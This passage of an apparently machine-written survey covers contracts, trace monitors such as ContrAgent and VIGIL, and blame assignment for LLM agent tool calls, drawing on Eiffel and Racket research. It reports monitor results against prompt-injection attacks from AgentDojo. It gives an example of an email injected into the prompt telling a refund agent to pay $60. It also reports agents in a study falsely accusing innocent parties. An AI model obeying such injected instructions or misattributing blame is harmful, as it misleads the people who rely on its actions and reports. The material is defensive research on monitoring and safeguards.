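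CoAgent notifies an agent when data the agent has read changes. The model judges whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. But the guarantee depends partly on the model, and a cheap model misjudged 5% of the notifications in one test, so a short conditional write is safer for payments.

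Two other systems implement transactions at the tool interface. *Atomix* (2026) delays making a tool's effect permanent, and *Cordon* (2026) stages the effects of a whole task and commits them together. Staging is useful for emails, which nobody can take back. If the harness holds the confirmation email until the refund has gone through, there is nothing to undo when the refund fails.

### Preconditions that make the caller wait

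Eiffel's designers faced the same problem when they added concurrency to the language through a model called SCOOP (Simple Concurrent Object-Oriented Programming). *Wait Conditions*, a section of a textbook by Meyer, calls it the "concurrent precondition paradox". The supplier needs the precondition to be true, but no client of a shared object can guarantee it.

SCOOP resolves the paradox by making a call with such a precondition wait until the shared object is free and the precondition is true. The call then has exclusive use of the object until the routine ends. One of the two $50 refunds would go through, and the other would wait, perhaps forever, for $50 to become available on the order.

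In *Contracts for concurrency*, Nienaltowski, Meyer and Ostroff (2007) acknowledge this risk and divide responsibility accordingly. The client is responsible for conditions on objects it controls, and the environment is responsible for the rest. If a condition on a controlled object is false, the call raises an error at once, because waiting couldn't make it true.

The shop can sort its own clauses in the same way. The tool should refuse a negative amount, because waiting will never make it positive. It should also refuse an amount larger than the room left on the order, because that room seldom grows. But a clerk may well approve the order tomorrow, so `is_approved` is worth waiting for, with a time limit.

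SCOOP does not extend this treatment to invariants. According to Eiffel's *Design by Contract in SCOOP*, a class invariant may not contain calls on objects that another processor (an independent thread of execution) handles, so it covers only state that the object's own processor controls. It makes sense to restrict tools in the same way, with the program that holds the data enforcing the invariants on it. Rules that span several tools need some other mechanism.

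### Rules about order

One such mechanism checks the trace, the ordered record of an agent's tool calls and their results. Researchers often write rules about traces in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. `G p` means that p is always true, `F p` means that p is true now or later, and `X p` means that p is true at the next action. `p U q` means that q is true now or later and p is true until then.

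| Rule | What a precondition on a single call would need | As a rule over the trace |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before approval | A stored approval | `((not refund) U approve) or G (not refund)` |
| At most five refunds | A stored count | `G (count(refund) <= 5)` |
| One confirmation after each refund | Nothing suffices, since a precondition can't require a later call | `G (refund → X confirm)` |

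Preconditions can enforce the first two rules if the right facts are stored, such as the shop's `is_approved`. They can also enforce most of the third. The shop can record that a confirmation is due and refuse the next refund until the agent has sent it, which covers every confirmation except the last.

The third formula requires the confirmation to be the agent's very next action. The looser `G (refund → F confirm)` allows a later confirmation but also accepts two refunds followed by a single confirmation.

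So whether the shop needs rules over traces depends largely on who can store the history. If the shop provides both the approval and the refund tool, its database has what it needs. If one company provides the payment tool and another the mail tool, neither has a record of calls to the other, but both sets of calls pass through the harness. (ToolGate's symbolic state is also a record outside the tools, but of facts, not of the order of calls.)

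### How ContrAgent judges a session

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks temporal rules on each proposed call or on a finished trace. It uses assume-guarantee contracts, which come from the design of physical systems such as aircraft and cars. Each contract has a set of variables, an assumption about the component's environment, and a guarantee that the component must keep if the assumption is true. Here the component is the agent, and the variables are yes-or-no tests on events, such as whether the agent has called a tool or whether an argument is within a limit. The environment includes tool results, user input, permissions and other agents. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the authorized amount.

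ContrAgent translates the assumption and the guarantee into finite automata, machines that read the trace one event at a time and change state according to fixed rules. "No refund before approval" needs three states: not approved, approved and violated. The machine starts in "not approved". An approval moves it to "approved" and a refund moves it to "violated", and it then stays in that state. ContrAgent keeps counts outside the automaton so that it remains finite. The actual program stores only the part of the formula that is still undecided and updates it after each event, instead of building the whole automaton.

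At every point in the session, each contract has one of three values:

- *Fail.* No continuation of the trace could satisfy the guarantee, and the assumption may still hold.
- *Idle.* No continuation could satisfy the assumption, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.
- *Active.* Neither of these is settled yet.

ContrAgent computes two verdicts from these values. The environment's verdict is bad if any contract is idle, and the agent's is bad if any contract has failed. The separate verdicts help assign fault by distinguishing a broken authorization service from a forbidden refund. During a session, ContrAgent blocks an event if either verdict turns bad.

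The paper's example has no assumption. Its guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits each refund to $42:

```
((not refund) U approve)  and  G (refund → amount <= 42)
```

Before the approval, the contract is active because an approval could still come. After the approval, the agent proposes a refund of $50. That makes the second part false whatever happens later, so the contract fails. ContrAgent then blocks the call before the tool runs and removes it from the trace, so the agent can try again with $40 and succeed.

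As the example also shows, such a formula can easily differ from what the shop means. After the $40 refund, the agent could issue another for $40, because the limit applies to each refund, not to their sum. ContrAgent's numeric tests compare a quantity only with a constant, so they cannot express `amount <= paid - refunded`. Two agents in separate sessions could also refund too much together even if each keeps to the limit, so the database still needs its conditional write. If a customer only asks about opening hours, the session ends in failure, because `U` requires an approval to occur. The version in the table above avoids this by also accepting sessions without refunds.

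Rules that require a later call are harder to enforce. Under `G (refund → F confirm)`, a monitor can't establish a violation from an unfinished trace, since the confirmation might be the next call. The contract stays active until the session ends, and fails then if the confirmation is missing. Just before the end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any required actions it hasn't taken. Under the stricter rule with `X`, ContrAgent can reject any action other than the confirmation, but the agent may still stop without sending one, because a monitor can't make a model produce a call. If the confirmation always has the same form, the simplest solution is for `issue_refund` to send it.

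### What ContrAgent's tests found

The main test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and hotels, each with a written operating procedure. It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per area, with three trials. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that the agent or the monitor stopped.

| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
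|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The model in the first row, which scored 32% on safety, had never been given the rules. Putting them in the prompt raised safety to 94%, close to ContrAgent's 98%. ContrAgent's main advantage over the prompt is that the agent completed far more of the permitted tasks. For procedures with ten or more constraints, success fell to 18% with the prompt but was 100% with ContrAgent. On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety dropped to 45% with the prompt and stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, though ContrAgent's success fell to 68%.

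SOPBench provides each procedure as a graph of constraints, which is much easier to turn into contracts than an ordinary policy document. The same contracts did less well in another of the paper's tests, catching about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe traces from many models, and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes the misses to rules absent from the contracts, but doesn't explain how these misses fit with 98% safety in the live test. For 19 of 23 models, the contracts wrongly flagged under 1% of safe traces.

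On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, ContrAgent checked recorded runs against 37 rules from the written policies. The benchmark itself scores only the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 reached the right state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the area, but it never did so without breaking a rule. Nearly all of this came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude 3.7 made four correct and compliant attempts on 59% of retail tasks, almost the same as its success rate when compliance is ignored. Other violations matter more, such as acting before looking up the customer's data usage, which o4-mini did in 46% of its successful telecom runs.

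On recorded prompt-injection attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, ContrAgent cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% by blocking calls to recipients that first appeared in a tool's output. It took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. A variant cut the rate to 1.7%, but its rules came from the attacks it was tested on. The task in another benchmark, R-Judge, is to decide whether each of 571 recorded runs was unsafe. ContrAgent scored 91.8% there on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people.

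These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may produce fewer unsafe traces for a monitor to catch. In the sample of recorded SOPBench runs, GPT-5 had 14 unsafe traces, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 417. Two of ContrAgent's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the open-source monitoring software that ContrAgent grew out of, so an independent replication would be valuable.

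### Tying the approval to the right order

A rule that some approval must come before a refund would let the approval of order A-71 open the way for a refund on A-17. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a monitor whose rules can require two events to share a value. In simplified form, the shop's rule would be:

```
refund with order = x   only after   approve with order = x
```

VIGIL has six basic forms of rule, including bans, required earlier steps and required later steps. It turns each rule and the recorded events into logical constraints, and a program called a solver checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies the event responsible. A language model drafts the rules from a tool's written instructions, but it doesn't check whether runs follow them.

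Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. VIGIL caught 69 of these and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec, whose rules apply to one planned action at a time, caught 34 and raised 12 false alarms. A language model given the whole run caught 48 and raised 5. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and AgentSpec scored almost the same.

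This is the most direct evidence that checks on single calls miss something, but the comparison's design favours VIGIL. The researchers selected runs whose rules can be verified from a trace, and they wrote AgentSpec's rules without access to stored history. A precondition that could check for a stored approval would presumably have caught some of the cases AgentSpec missed.

VIGIL's own errors came from two sources. It missed a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, because the trace recorded the script as a single call. It also stopped a harmless change to one calendar event, because the model had turned a rule about bulk changes into a rule about all changes. In a separate study of 216 runs with published tool bundles, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them.

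### Where the data goes

Calls can also come in the right order and still disclose information they shouldn't. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that resolves calendar conflicts. When a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and notifies the colleagues involved, as required, but its email mentions the treatment.

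They propose two rules for this agent. The first, on call order, requires every change to an event to be followed directly by emails to all attendees. The second, on data flow, bars the user's private data from emails to anyone else. Each data flow or sequence of calls would be blocked, required, allowed, or referred to the user. For this to work, tools offered through the Model Context Protocol would have to label what they can do and how confidential and trustworthy their data is.

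Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of the design with Alloy, a program that searches every possible trace up to a set length. With the rules in force, Alloy found no leak, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. They have not yet built a system that enforces the rules on real calls.

The hard part will be following the data through the language model, because a private title in the prompt may influence anything the model writes. ContrAgent's check on recipients compares values and, according to the paper, can't follow information that the model has reworded. A rule that blocks every email after the agent has read the calendar would be reliable, but the agent could no longer do its job. Removing unrelated events from the prompt before the model writes the email seems a better compromise.

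### What would settle whether trace rules are worth the cost

Running a trace monitor takes very little time. ContrAgent's check added 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo, and VIGIL's solver took 0.27 seconds per run. The larger burden is writing the rules, correcting them and dealing with false alarms, and neither paper measures how much human work went into its rules.

Neither paper compares its monitor with tools that already have good checks. A fair experiment would give current models tools that check and act in one step, and that store approvals, counts and unsent confirmations. Half the runs would also include a trace monitor. Several agents would work on the same records, and people who had not written the rules would judge the harm from the final state. The researchers would also count the legitimate tasks that each version blocked and the hours they spent on its rules. If the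 monitor prevented little additional harm, the shop should reserve trace rules for duties that span tools from different suppliers, where no single database holds the history.

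## How software contracts assign blame, and how well blame finds bugs

After a contract check fails, a programmer still has to find the code that needs repair. Under Meyer's rule, the caller is at fault if a precondition failed, and the routine is at fault if a postcondition failed. Contract researchers use "blame" to mean naming the component that broke its obligation. The rule works for `issue_refund`, whose arguments are an order and a number, but it doesn't work when one routine receives another as an argument.

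### Routines that receive routines

Suppose the shop recalls a product and writes a routine `refund_all(choose_amount)`, whose argument is a function. For each order, `refund_all` passes `choose_amount` the amount still refundable, and `choose_amount` returns the amount to pay. The contract requires `choose_amount` to return zero or more whenever it receives a positive number.

`refund_all` can't test this on entry, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a function will always behave as required. The simple rule also assigns blame wrongly. A requirement on an argument is a precondition, so any failure involving `choose_amount` would be the fault of whoever called `refund_all`, even if the bug is in `refund_all` because it passed `choose_amount` a negative number.

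Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, solved both problems. Their example is a function g that takes a function f as its argument:

```
g : (number above 9 → number from 0 to 99) → number from 0 to 99
```

The part in parentheses is the contract for f. After g receives f, the system waits until something calls f to check this contract, because only then is there a number to test. If g calls f with 0, the system blames g, because 0 isn't above 9. If g calls f with 10 and f returns −10, the system blames g's caller, which supplied f.

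Under Findler and Felleisen's general rule, g is responsible for a condition in its contract if the condition stands to the left of an even number of arrows. If the number is odd, g's caller is responsible.

| Condition | Arrows to its right that it is an argument of | Who supplies the value | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| f's argument is above 9 | 2 | g, when it calls f | g |
| f's result is from 0 to 99 | 1 | f, which came from g's caller | g's caller |
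| g's result is from 0 to 99 | 0 | g | g |

For a function that takes only numbers, the count is 1 for the argument and 0 for the result, which gives Meyer's rule again.

*Correct Blame for Contracts*, by Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, describes a check as carrying two labels. The first names the party to blame if the value fails, and the second names the other party. When a function under contract is called, the check on its result keeps the labels in order and the check on its argument swaps them, so the software doesn't have to count arrows. The contract on g starts with the labels (g, caller). Since f is an argument of g, its labels are (caller, g). The number that g passes to f is also an argument, so the labels swap back to (g, caller), and g is to blame if the number is bad.

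Because a function's contract is checked only when the function is called, a failure can appear long after the faulty function was handed over. DrScheme, a programming environment, lets plug-ins register functions that build panels for its preferences window, and it calls them only when the user opens the window. If a plug-in's function returns the wrong panel, the contract fails then, in code unrelated to the plug-in. The system therefore has to record where each contract was set up. Without such a system, the programmer would have to write a check at every place that calls a registered function, and Findler and Felleisen point out that these places are often in collaborators' code.

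### When the contract misuses a value

Many postconditions mention the routine's arguments, as `refunded = old refunded + amount` does. Researchers call such contracts dependent. If the argument is a function, evaluating the postcondition may involve calling it, and the contract's own code can then call it wrongly. Dimoulas and colleagues give an example with a server, which provides a routine, and a client, which calls it. In plain notation:

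```
the client passes    f(x) = x
the server returns   f(42)

condition on f:      given a positive number, it returns a positive number
postcondition:       f(0) > -1
```

The server calls f with 42, which the contract allows, and f returns 42. Only the postcondition breaks the condition on f, by calling it with 0. What happens next depends on how the system checks dependent contracts:

- *Lax* checking doesn't enforce the condition on f inside the postcondition. The call f(0) returns 0, the postcondition holds, and the program returns 42. Nobody learns that the contract is flawed.
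- *Picky* checking enforces the condition there too, with the same labels as in the server's own code. The test on 0 fails and the system blames the server.
- *Indy* checking also enforces it, but treats the contract as an independent third party. The test fails and the system blames the contract.

In a second example, the client's function is the one that receives another function. Picky checking then blames the client, again for a call that only the contract made. A programmer who trusted either report would search a module with no bug in it.

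Dimoulas and colleagues use these cases to define correct blame. A system may blame a party only if that party controlled the flow of the value into the check that failed. To make this precise, they record each value's owners, the components it came from or passed through. Whenever a check runs, the party it could blame must own the value, and the condition being checked must be one of that party's obligations. They prove that lax and indy checking always satisfy this and that picky checking does not. Lax checking misses some errors, but indy checking reports an error in exactly the same programs as picky checking.

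The contract can also share a blame label with one of the two parties. Racket treats a contract on a module's exports as part of the exporting module and blames that module for flaws in the contract. This is reasonable when the same people wrote the module and the contract.

### Following blame to the bug

A contract can correctly blame a component that handled a bad value even though the bug is in another component. Suppose the shop's code requests a $60 refund because a lookup routine wrongly reported that $60 was left. The contract on `issue_refund` correctly blames the code that made the request, but the bug is in the lookup. Programmers then give the lookup a stricter contract and run the program again, which shifts the blame to the lookup.

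In 2020, Lazarek, King and colleagues, in *Does Blame Shifting Work?*, tested whether this procedure leads to the bug. Their introductory example is a program that lists prime numbers by removing multiples:

1. The contract on `primes` requires every number in the list to be prime. The second number is 4, so the system blames `primes`, whose code is fine.
2. `primes` gets its numbers from `sieve`. A contract that requires `sieve` to return integers changes nothing, because 4 is an integer. A contract that forbids any number divisible by an earlier one shifts the blame to `sieve`.
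3. The code of `sieve` is also fine. It relies on `sift`, which should remove the multiples of a given number. A contract that requires this shifts the blame to `sift`, where a test compares a remainder with 1 instead of 0.

In the experiment, an algorithm replaced the programmer. The researchers chose seven Racket programs with 10 to 59 components each and planted one small bug at a time, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. They wrote contracts for each component at three levels: no conditions, conditions on types, and as full a description of correct behaviour as they could write. The algorithm starts from a random mixture of levels in which some contract fails. It raises the blamed component's contract by one level, runs the program again, and repeats this until the blamed component already has its strictest contract. The search succeeds if that component contains the bug.

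Of the 43,745 searches, 99.4% succeeded. This is strong evidence that blame can locate a bug once a contract has detected it. The success rate doesn't show how many bugs contracts detect, because every search began with a failed contract and the experiment excluded bugs that even the strictest contracts missed.

All 276 failures came from one program, which draws maps for a game, and they made up 7.4% of that program's searches. In a simplified version, two functions take numbers from a shared list: 1, 2, 3, 30. The first should take two numbers and the second should take one, and both pass their numbers to a routine that accepts nothing above 10. A bug makes the first function take three numbers, so the second gets 30 and is blamed for passing it on, although it did what it should.

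Racket's library supports no contract that could move the blame to the first function, because the broken rule limits how many numbers that function may take. Programmers could enforce such a limit only by writing their own contracts that share a counter. ContrAgent's rules over traces can express such limits, so contracts on call order could improve how blame is assigned as well as prevent bad calls.

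In three searches on another program, the blame moved away from the bug before reaching it. Lazarek and colleagues attribute this to their distance measure, which doesn't count steps taken by the contracts' own code.

### What blame adds to an ordinary error message

A failed check stops the program and usually produces a stack trace, a list of the calls in progress at that moment. A programmer might find the bug from the stack trace alone. Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues acknowledged in *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* (2021) that the 2020 experiment couldn't rule this out, so they compared searches that use blame with searches that use only the stack trace.

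Their setting was gradual typing, in which some modules of a program declare types and others don't. The types at the border between two such modules work like simple contracts. The study compared three designs:

- *Natural* wraps functions and other values that cross the border in checks, using Findler and Felleisen's method, and blames one module.
- *Transient* has typed code test only the outermost shape of a value, for instance that it is a list, and blames a sequence of modules.
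- *Erasure* discards the types before the program runs, so the only errors are the language's own. TypeScript works this way.

The researchers call their algorithm the rational programmer, after the rational actor of economics. It adds types to the module that the error message blames and runs the program again. The search succeeds when the algorithm reaches the faulty module and the type checker rejects that module. The version without blame instead adds types to the first untyped module in the stack trace. The experiment covered 72,192 scenarios, based on ten programs and 752 planted bugs.

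Searches with blame succeeded in 85% to 90% of scenarios, and searches without it in less than 80%. Under Natural, blame led to the bug in about 11% of scenarios where the stack trace did not, and the reverse never happened. In one scenario from a card game, a module offered a method under a different name from the one its client expected. The stack trace listed only the main module, which already had types, while blame pointed to the faulty module.

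The overall success rates are uncertain because the paper also counts 1,748 failures for Natural with blame, which would mean a success rate of about 98%. The gap of 11 percentage points is more reliable because it agrees with the paper's other breakdowns.

Blame helped the algorithm find more bugs, but it didn't shorten the searches that succeeded with or without it, most of which needed types for only one module. Blame also failed in some cases. In 40 scenarios, Natural blamed a module that was already typed and had no bug, because of known defects in Typed Racket, the version of Racket with types. In 967 scenarios, Transient returned an empty sequence. Tracking blame also made programs under Transient 133 times slower on average.

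The experiment probably understates the value of blame, because the researchers used only bugs that cause an error even under Erasure, so that every method had an error to start from. A small trial without this restriction, on three of the programs, suggested that Natural with blame may be much more useful than the other methods.

### When the interface is wrong

Racket's blame messages include the words "assuming the contract is correct". *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the contract is wrong. Programmers often use an untyped library through a type interface, a separate description of its types that someone other than the library's author may have written. The researchers planted mistakes in such interfaces, for example by swapping the types of two arguments, and made the client code follow the mistaken version.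 This gave 29,400 scenarios, again from ten programs.

| What the search used | Scenarios in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Natural, with blame | nearly 90% |
| Transient, with blame | nearly 70% |
| Erasure, stack trace only | just under 65% |
| Transient, stack trace only | slightly less than Erasure |
| Natural, stack trace only | about 45% |

Blame typically falls on the library first because the algorithm assumes the interface is right. The algorithm then adds types to the library, and the type checker reports that they conflict with the interface. The library is correct, but blaming it still leads to the boundary where it disagrees with the interface, which is enough to find the mistake.

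The bottom row of the table is more surprising because Natural, which has the most thorough checks, did worst without blame. It catches a mistake early, as the value crosses the border, when the calls in progress are mostly in the client's modules. The stack trace therefore leads to code that isn't at fault. In about 11,500 scenarios, Natural's checks detected the mistake but the stack trace gave the search no useful module to check next. Under Erasure, the program keeps running until an operation fails, and the stack trace from that later point is more often helpful. An early check should therefore report both that a value was rejected and where it came from.

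These figures favour Natural a little, because the researchers kept only mistakes that Natural detects. Natural's checks are also too slow for everyday use in many programs. Lazarek and colleagues suggest running programs under Erasure and switching to Natural with blame to reproduce and debug a failure.

### What the experiments take for granted

That advice and all three experiments depend on being able to reproduce the failure. The algorithm changes a contract or adds types, runs the program again, and attributes any difference to that change. The researchers therefore used programs that behave the same way on every run. In the 2020 study, checking whether a value belonged to a set could alter Racket's internal numbering of values, which could change the order in which the program went through a set. Lazarek and colleagues had to replace Racket's data structures with versions that keep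 a stable order. A language model may request $60 on one run and $50 on the next, so a failure on the first run may not recur on the second.

Each program also contained exactly one bug, in one known component. Real faults can involve several components, such as a lookup that returns a stale total and a caller that never requests a fresh one. It is then unclear which component the search should end on.

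The method also needs a stricter contract at every step. In the 2020 study, the researchers had written all the contracts in advance, and in the later studies a typed version of each module was ready to swap in. A working programmer would have to write these contracts or types during the search, and may get them wrong. None of the studies measured how long that takes, so a module that needs ten minutes of work counts the same as one that needs a day. They also did not observe people, who may guess or take shortcuts instead of following the algorithm's procedure.

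The algorithm can change any module, including those in the library, but a company that uses someone else's library often can't. When Lazarek and colleagues excluded from the 2023 results any search that had to add types to library code, Natural with blame was still the best method by a wide margin, and searches based on stack traces never succeeded. A search designed only for client code might do better than this recount suggests. A programmer who can't change the library can report the fault to its authors, and blame helps show whom to contact.

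## Who is at fault when a language model breaks a precondition

Assigning blame in ordinary software locates a defect, identifies what a programmer should change, and helps settle who is responsible for any harm. One answer often covers all three, because the faulty line has an author who can correct it. When the caller is a language model, the three answers can differ.

Finding the defect is harder because no line of code computed the wrong amount, and the mistake may have come from the shop's instructions, the tool's description, an earlier tool result or a sentence in an email. Blame searches like those on Racket programs also work only if the failure recurs, and with a model it may not.

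Deciding what to change is partly separate from deciding who is at fault. A programmer usually can't repair the model but can reword the tool's description or add a check, and either may stop the failure even if the model caused it. A person or a company has to be responsible for harm, since a model has no money to compensate anyone.

### One wrong refund, five causes

Suppose `issue_refund` receives a call for $60 on an order with $80 paid and $30 refunded. The tool refuses and reports that the amount exceeds the $50 left. It would return the same report in all of these cases:

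| Cause | What happened | Who could have prevented it | What they would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague description | The description limits a refund to "what the customer paid" and omits earlier refunds | The tool's author | The description |
| Stale balance | A lookup showed $20 refunded, and a clerk then refunded another $10 | The harness developer | Look up the order again just before the call |
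| Injected instruction | An email in the prompt tells the model to refund $60 | The sender; failing that, the harness developer | Take the amount from the database, or have a clerk confirm it |
| User's request | The customer asks for $60 and the model passes the figure on | The harness developer | Require a lookup first, so that the model can explain the $50 limit |
| Model error | The prompt contains the right limit and totals, and the model still writes 60 | The model's developer, or the shop | Train or choose a better model, or let code work out "everything that is left" |

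Under Meyer's rule, the client is always at fault, which doesn't help anyone choose among the five repairs. That verdict is also doubtful in the case of the vague description, because the model met the precondition as described, but the tool enforced a stricter one that the model was never given. If the description counts as the contract, the supplier is at fault.

A log narrows the list of possible causes because it contains the text of any email and the time of each lookup. To test a suspected cause, a developer can change one thing in the prompt that led to the call and run the model many times with and without the change, since a single rerun would prove little. Suppose the model requests $60 in 40 of 100 runs with the email in the prompt and in 2 of 100 without it. The email then accounts for most of the bad calls.

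Causes can also combine. If the customer asks for $60 and the description omits earlier refunds, correcting either the description or the lookup might have prevented the call, and neither is more clearly the defect than the other.

### Telling a bad result from a broken checker

The harness has to react to a failed check before anyone knows whether the model's work is wrong or the checker is broken. It should send the model the reason for the failure and let it try again if the work is wrong, but stop the run if the checker is broken, because another attempt would be pointless.

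The two situations can produce the same error, so the error's severity doesn't show which one has occurred. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who designed the bounded loop, give the example of a file that should contain JSON but won't parse. If the model wrote the file, the harness should ask it for a corrected one. If the file holds the checker's own reference data, nothing the model is allowed to do will repair it.

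Their solution is to decide by ownership. Before the run, the loop's author lists the files that the model may not write, which a careful author does anyway to prevent tampering. The checker then returns one of three verdicts:

- *Pass*: the checker evaluated its condition, and the condition holds.
- *Reject*: the work fails the condition, or the model's own file is missing, empty or malformed in a way that leaves the condition unmet.
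- *Incapacity*: someone called the checker incorrectly, or a protected file is missing or unreadable.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that exactly one verdict applies to any set of files, provided that the checker terminates and follows the rule. The harness can find that verdict without consulting the model or the history of the run. Before they wrote the rule, 24 checkers in their catalogue reported that they could not judge when the model's file was empty or malformed. When a model wrote broken JSON, the run therefore ended without the model being asked to fix it. The mistake also distorted their tests of the checkers, because 84 of 233 deliberately damaged files counted as "not judged" and were left out of the error rate.

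If the model gives the refund amount as "sixty", the model is responsible for fixing it, and the tool should return an error that the model can act on. If the checker can't get a response from the database, the shop is responsible, and the tool should stop without paying. This rule determines who should act next but doesn't establish where the error began, because it detects a problem with the reference data only when the checker can't read the data. If the database is readable but wrongly shows $30 refunded when the true figure is $10, the checker rejects a valid call for $60.

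### How well fault can be traced

Failure attribution is researchers' term for finding what caused a run to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that cause as the earliest step whose error makes the run fail. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies that step. Agent accuracy only requires the method to identify the right agent, which may have taken many steps.

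The standard benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its creators' best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step at fault, according to *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026).

Even the correct label can be disputed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators had to discuss some runs until they agreed, for instance when the cause could have been either bad reasoning or an uninformative tool result. A stale balance would be ambiguous in the same way. The labels also cover only steps in the transcript. A vague tool description isn't a step, so a method could score 100% on such a benchmark without identifying the text a developer should rewrite.

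Some methods already use something like contracts. AgentRx, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) surveys, has a language model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, tests every step against them, and gives the results to a judge. Its categories, which *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) reproduces, separate invalid tool calls from infrastructure failures and guardrail blocks. But "invalid" there means malformed, so the $60 call, which has the right form, would need some other category.

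Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, borrow directly from Findler and Felleisen's contract blame. They treat every handoff of information as having an unwritten contract, under which the receiver must preserve the source's meaning, must not treat a guess as a fact, and must respect the task's requirements. BLADE works in three stages, all of which use Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers:

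1. *Find the sources.* For each step, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps links with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. *Audit the handoffs.* BLADE takes up to two likely sources for each step, and Jev judges how the step used them. The result is a kept contract, a breach, or an error that the step inherited or repaired.
3. *Diagnose the run.* Jev reads the whole transcript together with these findings and picks the decisive step. It can pick a step without any finding, since a breach may do no harm.

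In one failed run, a program correctly reported that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair reached the final answer. The misreading was a breach, and later steps only passed on the error. Similarly, a model that misreads a correct balance would commit a breach, while one that copies a stale balance would only pass on an earlier error.

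Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs. The figures in this table are step accuracies. In the baseline, Jev identifies the decisive step without any audit.

| Source of the runs | Failures | Baseline | BLADE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% | 6.9 |
| Who&When, generated systems | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0 |
| Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 80.9% | 2.2 |
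| DyLAN | Planted | 52.6% | 56.6% | 4.0 |
| MetaGPT | Planted | 54.3% | 65.4% | 11.1 |
| Average of the five | | 52.0% | 57.6% | 5.6 |

Average agent accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 60.3% for the baseline. The audits themselves seem to help, because they added 2.4 to 3.4 points over the links alone on the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this. The whole analysis cost about $1.90.

BLADE's absolute accuracy matters more to a developer than its gains, and on the hand-built system it named the wrong step more than two times in three. A binary search of the transcript did equally well there. Only 184 of the runs failed naturally, and in those a local breach was a weak clue to the decisive step. A decision flagged for a breach was the decisive step 59.5% of the time on the Magentic-One runs, but only 11.9% of the time on Who&When. All these results use a single judging model, so a stronger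 one might do better.

Like other methods of this kind, BLADE estimates whether a correction would have made the run succeed, without testing it. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to assess whether a correct alternative was available at each suspect step and whether it would have prevented the failure. The shop could test the correction for the refund, as with the email above.

### When the evidence contains an accusation

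An investigator may not have a full log. If the shop, the payment company and the courier each run their own agent, each may release only a report. Arslan simulated this with a supply chain of six agents from different companies and placed a defect at one of the first five links. The defect was either a figure that contradicted the records or a missing document.

When a document was missing, agents running GPT-4.1 Mini named the first link as the origin in 95% of cases, although the experiment spread the defects evenly over the five links. A separate model, acting as auditor, found the true origin in 26.0% of cases when it read the agents' reports, little better than the 20% expected from guessing. It found the origin in 63.9% of cases when it read the underlying documents.

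Most of the damage occurred when no agent had named the true origin. In those cases, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the documents. When Arslan deleted the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports, accuracy on these cases rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. With GPT-5 as the auditor, it rose from 5.0% to 28.1%. But when an agent had named the true origin, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. In a second simulation, of a software supply chain, the gain was larger and the deletion caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the other cases.

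The auditor also repeated agents' false accusations. In runs without a defect where at least one GPT-4.1 Mini agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company 34.4% of the time. It accused nobody in the 7,996 runs where every agent had kept silent.

The cases are synthetic, and Arslan presents the deletion test as exploratory, but its result recurred with other auditors and in the second simulation. A refund log should therefore keep observations, such as the requested amount, the two totals and the time of the lookup, separate from any model's opinion about the cause. Investigators can then examine the evidence before reading the opinion.

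### The case for holding the deployer or developer responsible

If tracing is this unreliable, a simpler rule is to hold the company that built or deployed the system responsible, whatever the cause inside it. The shop chooses the model, the tools and their permissions. It can make nearly every repair in the five-cause table or require a supplier to make it. It can also pay damages, which the model cannot.

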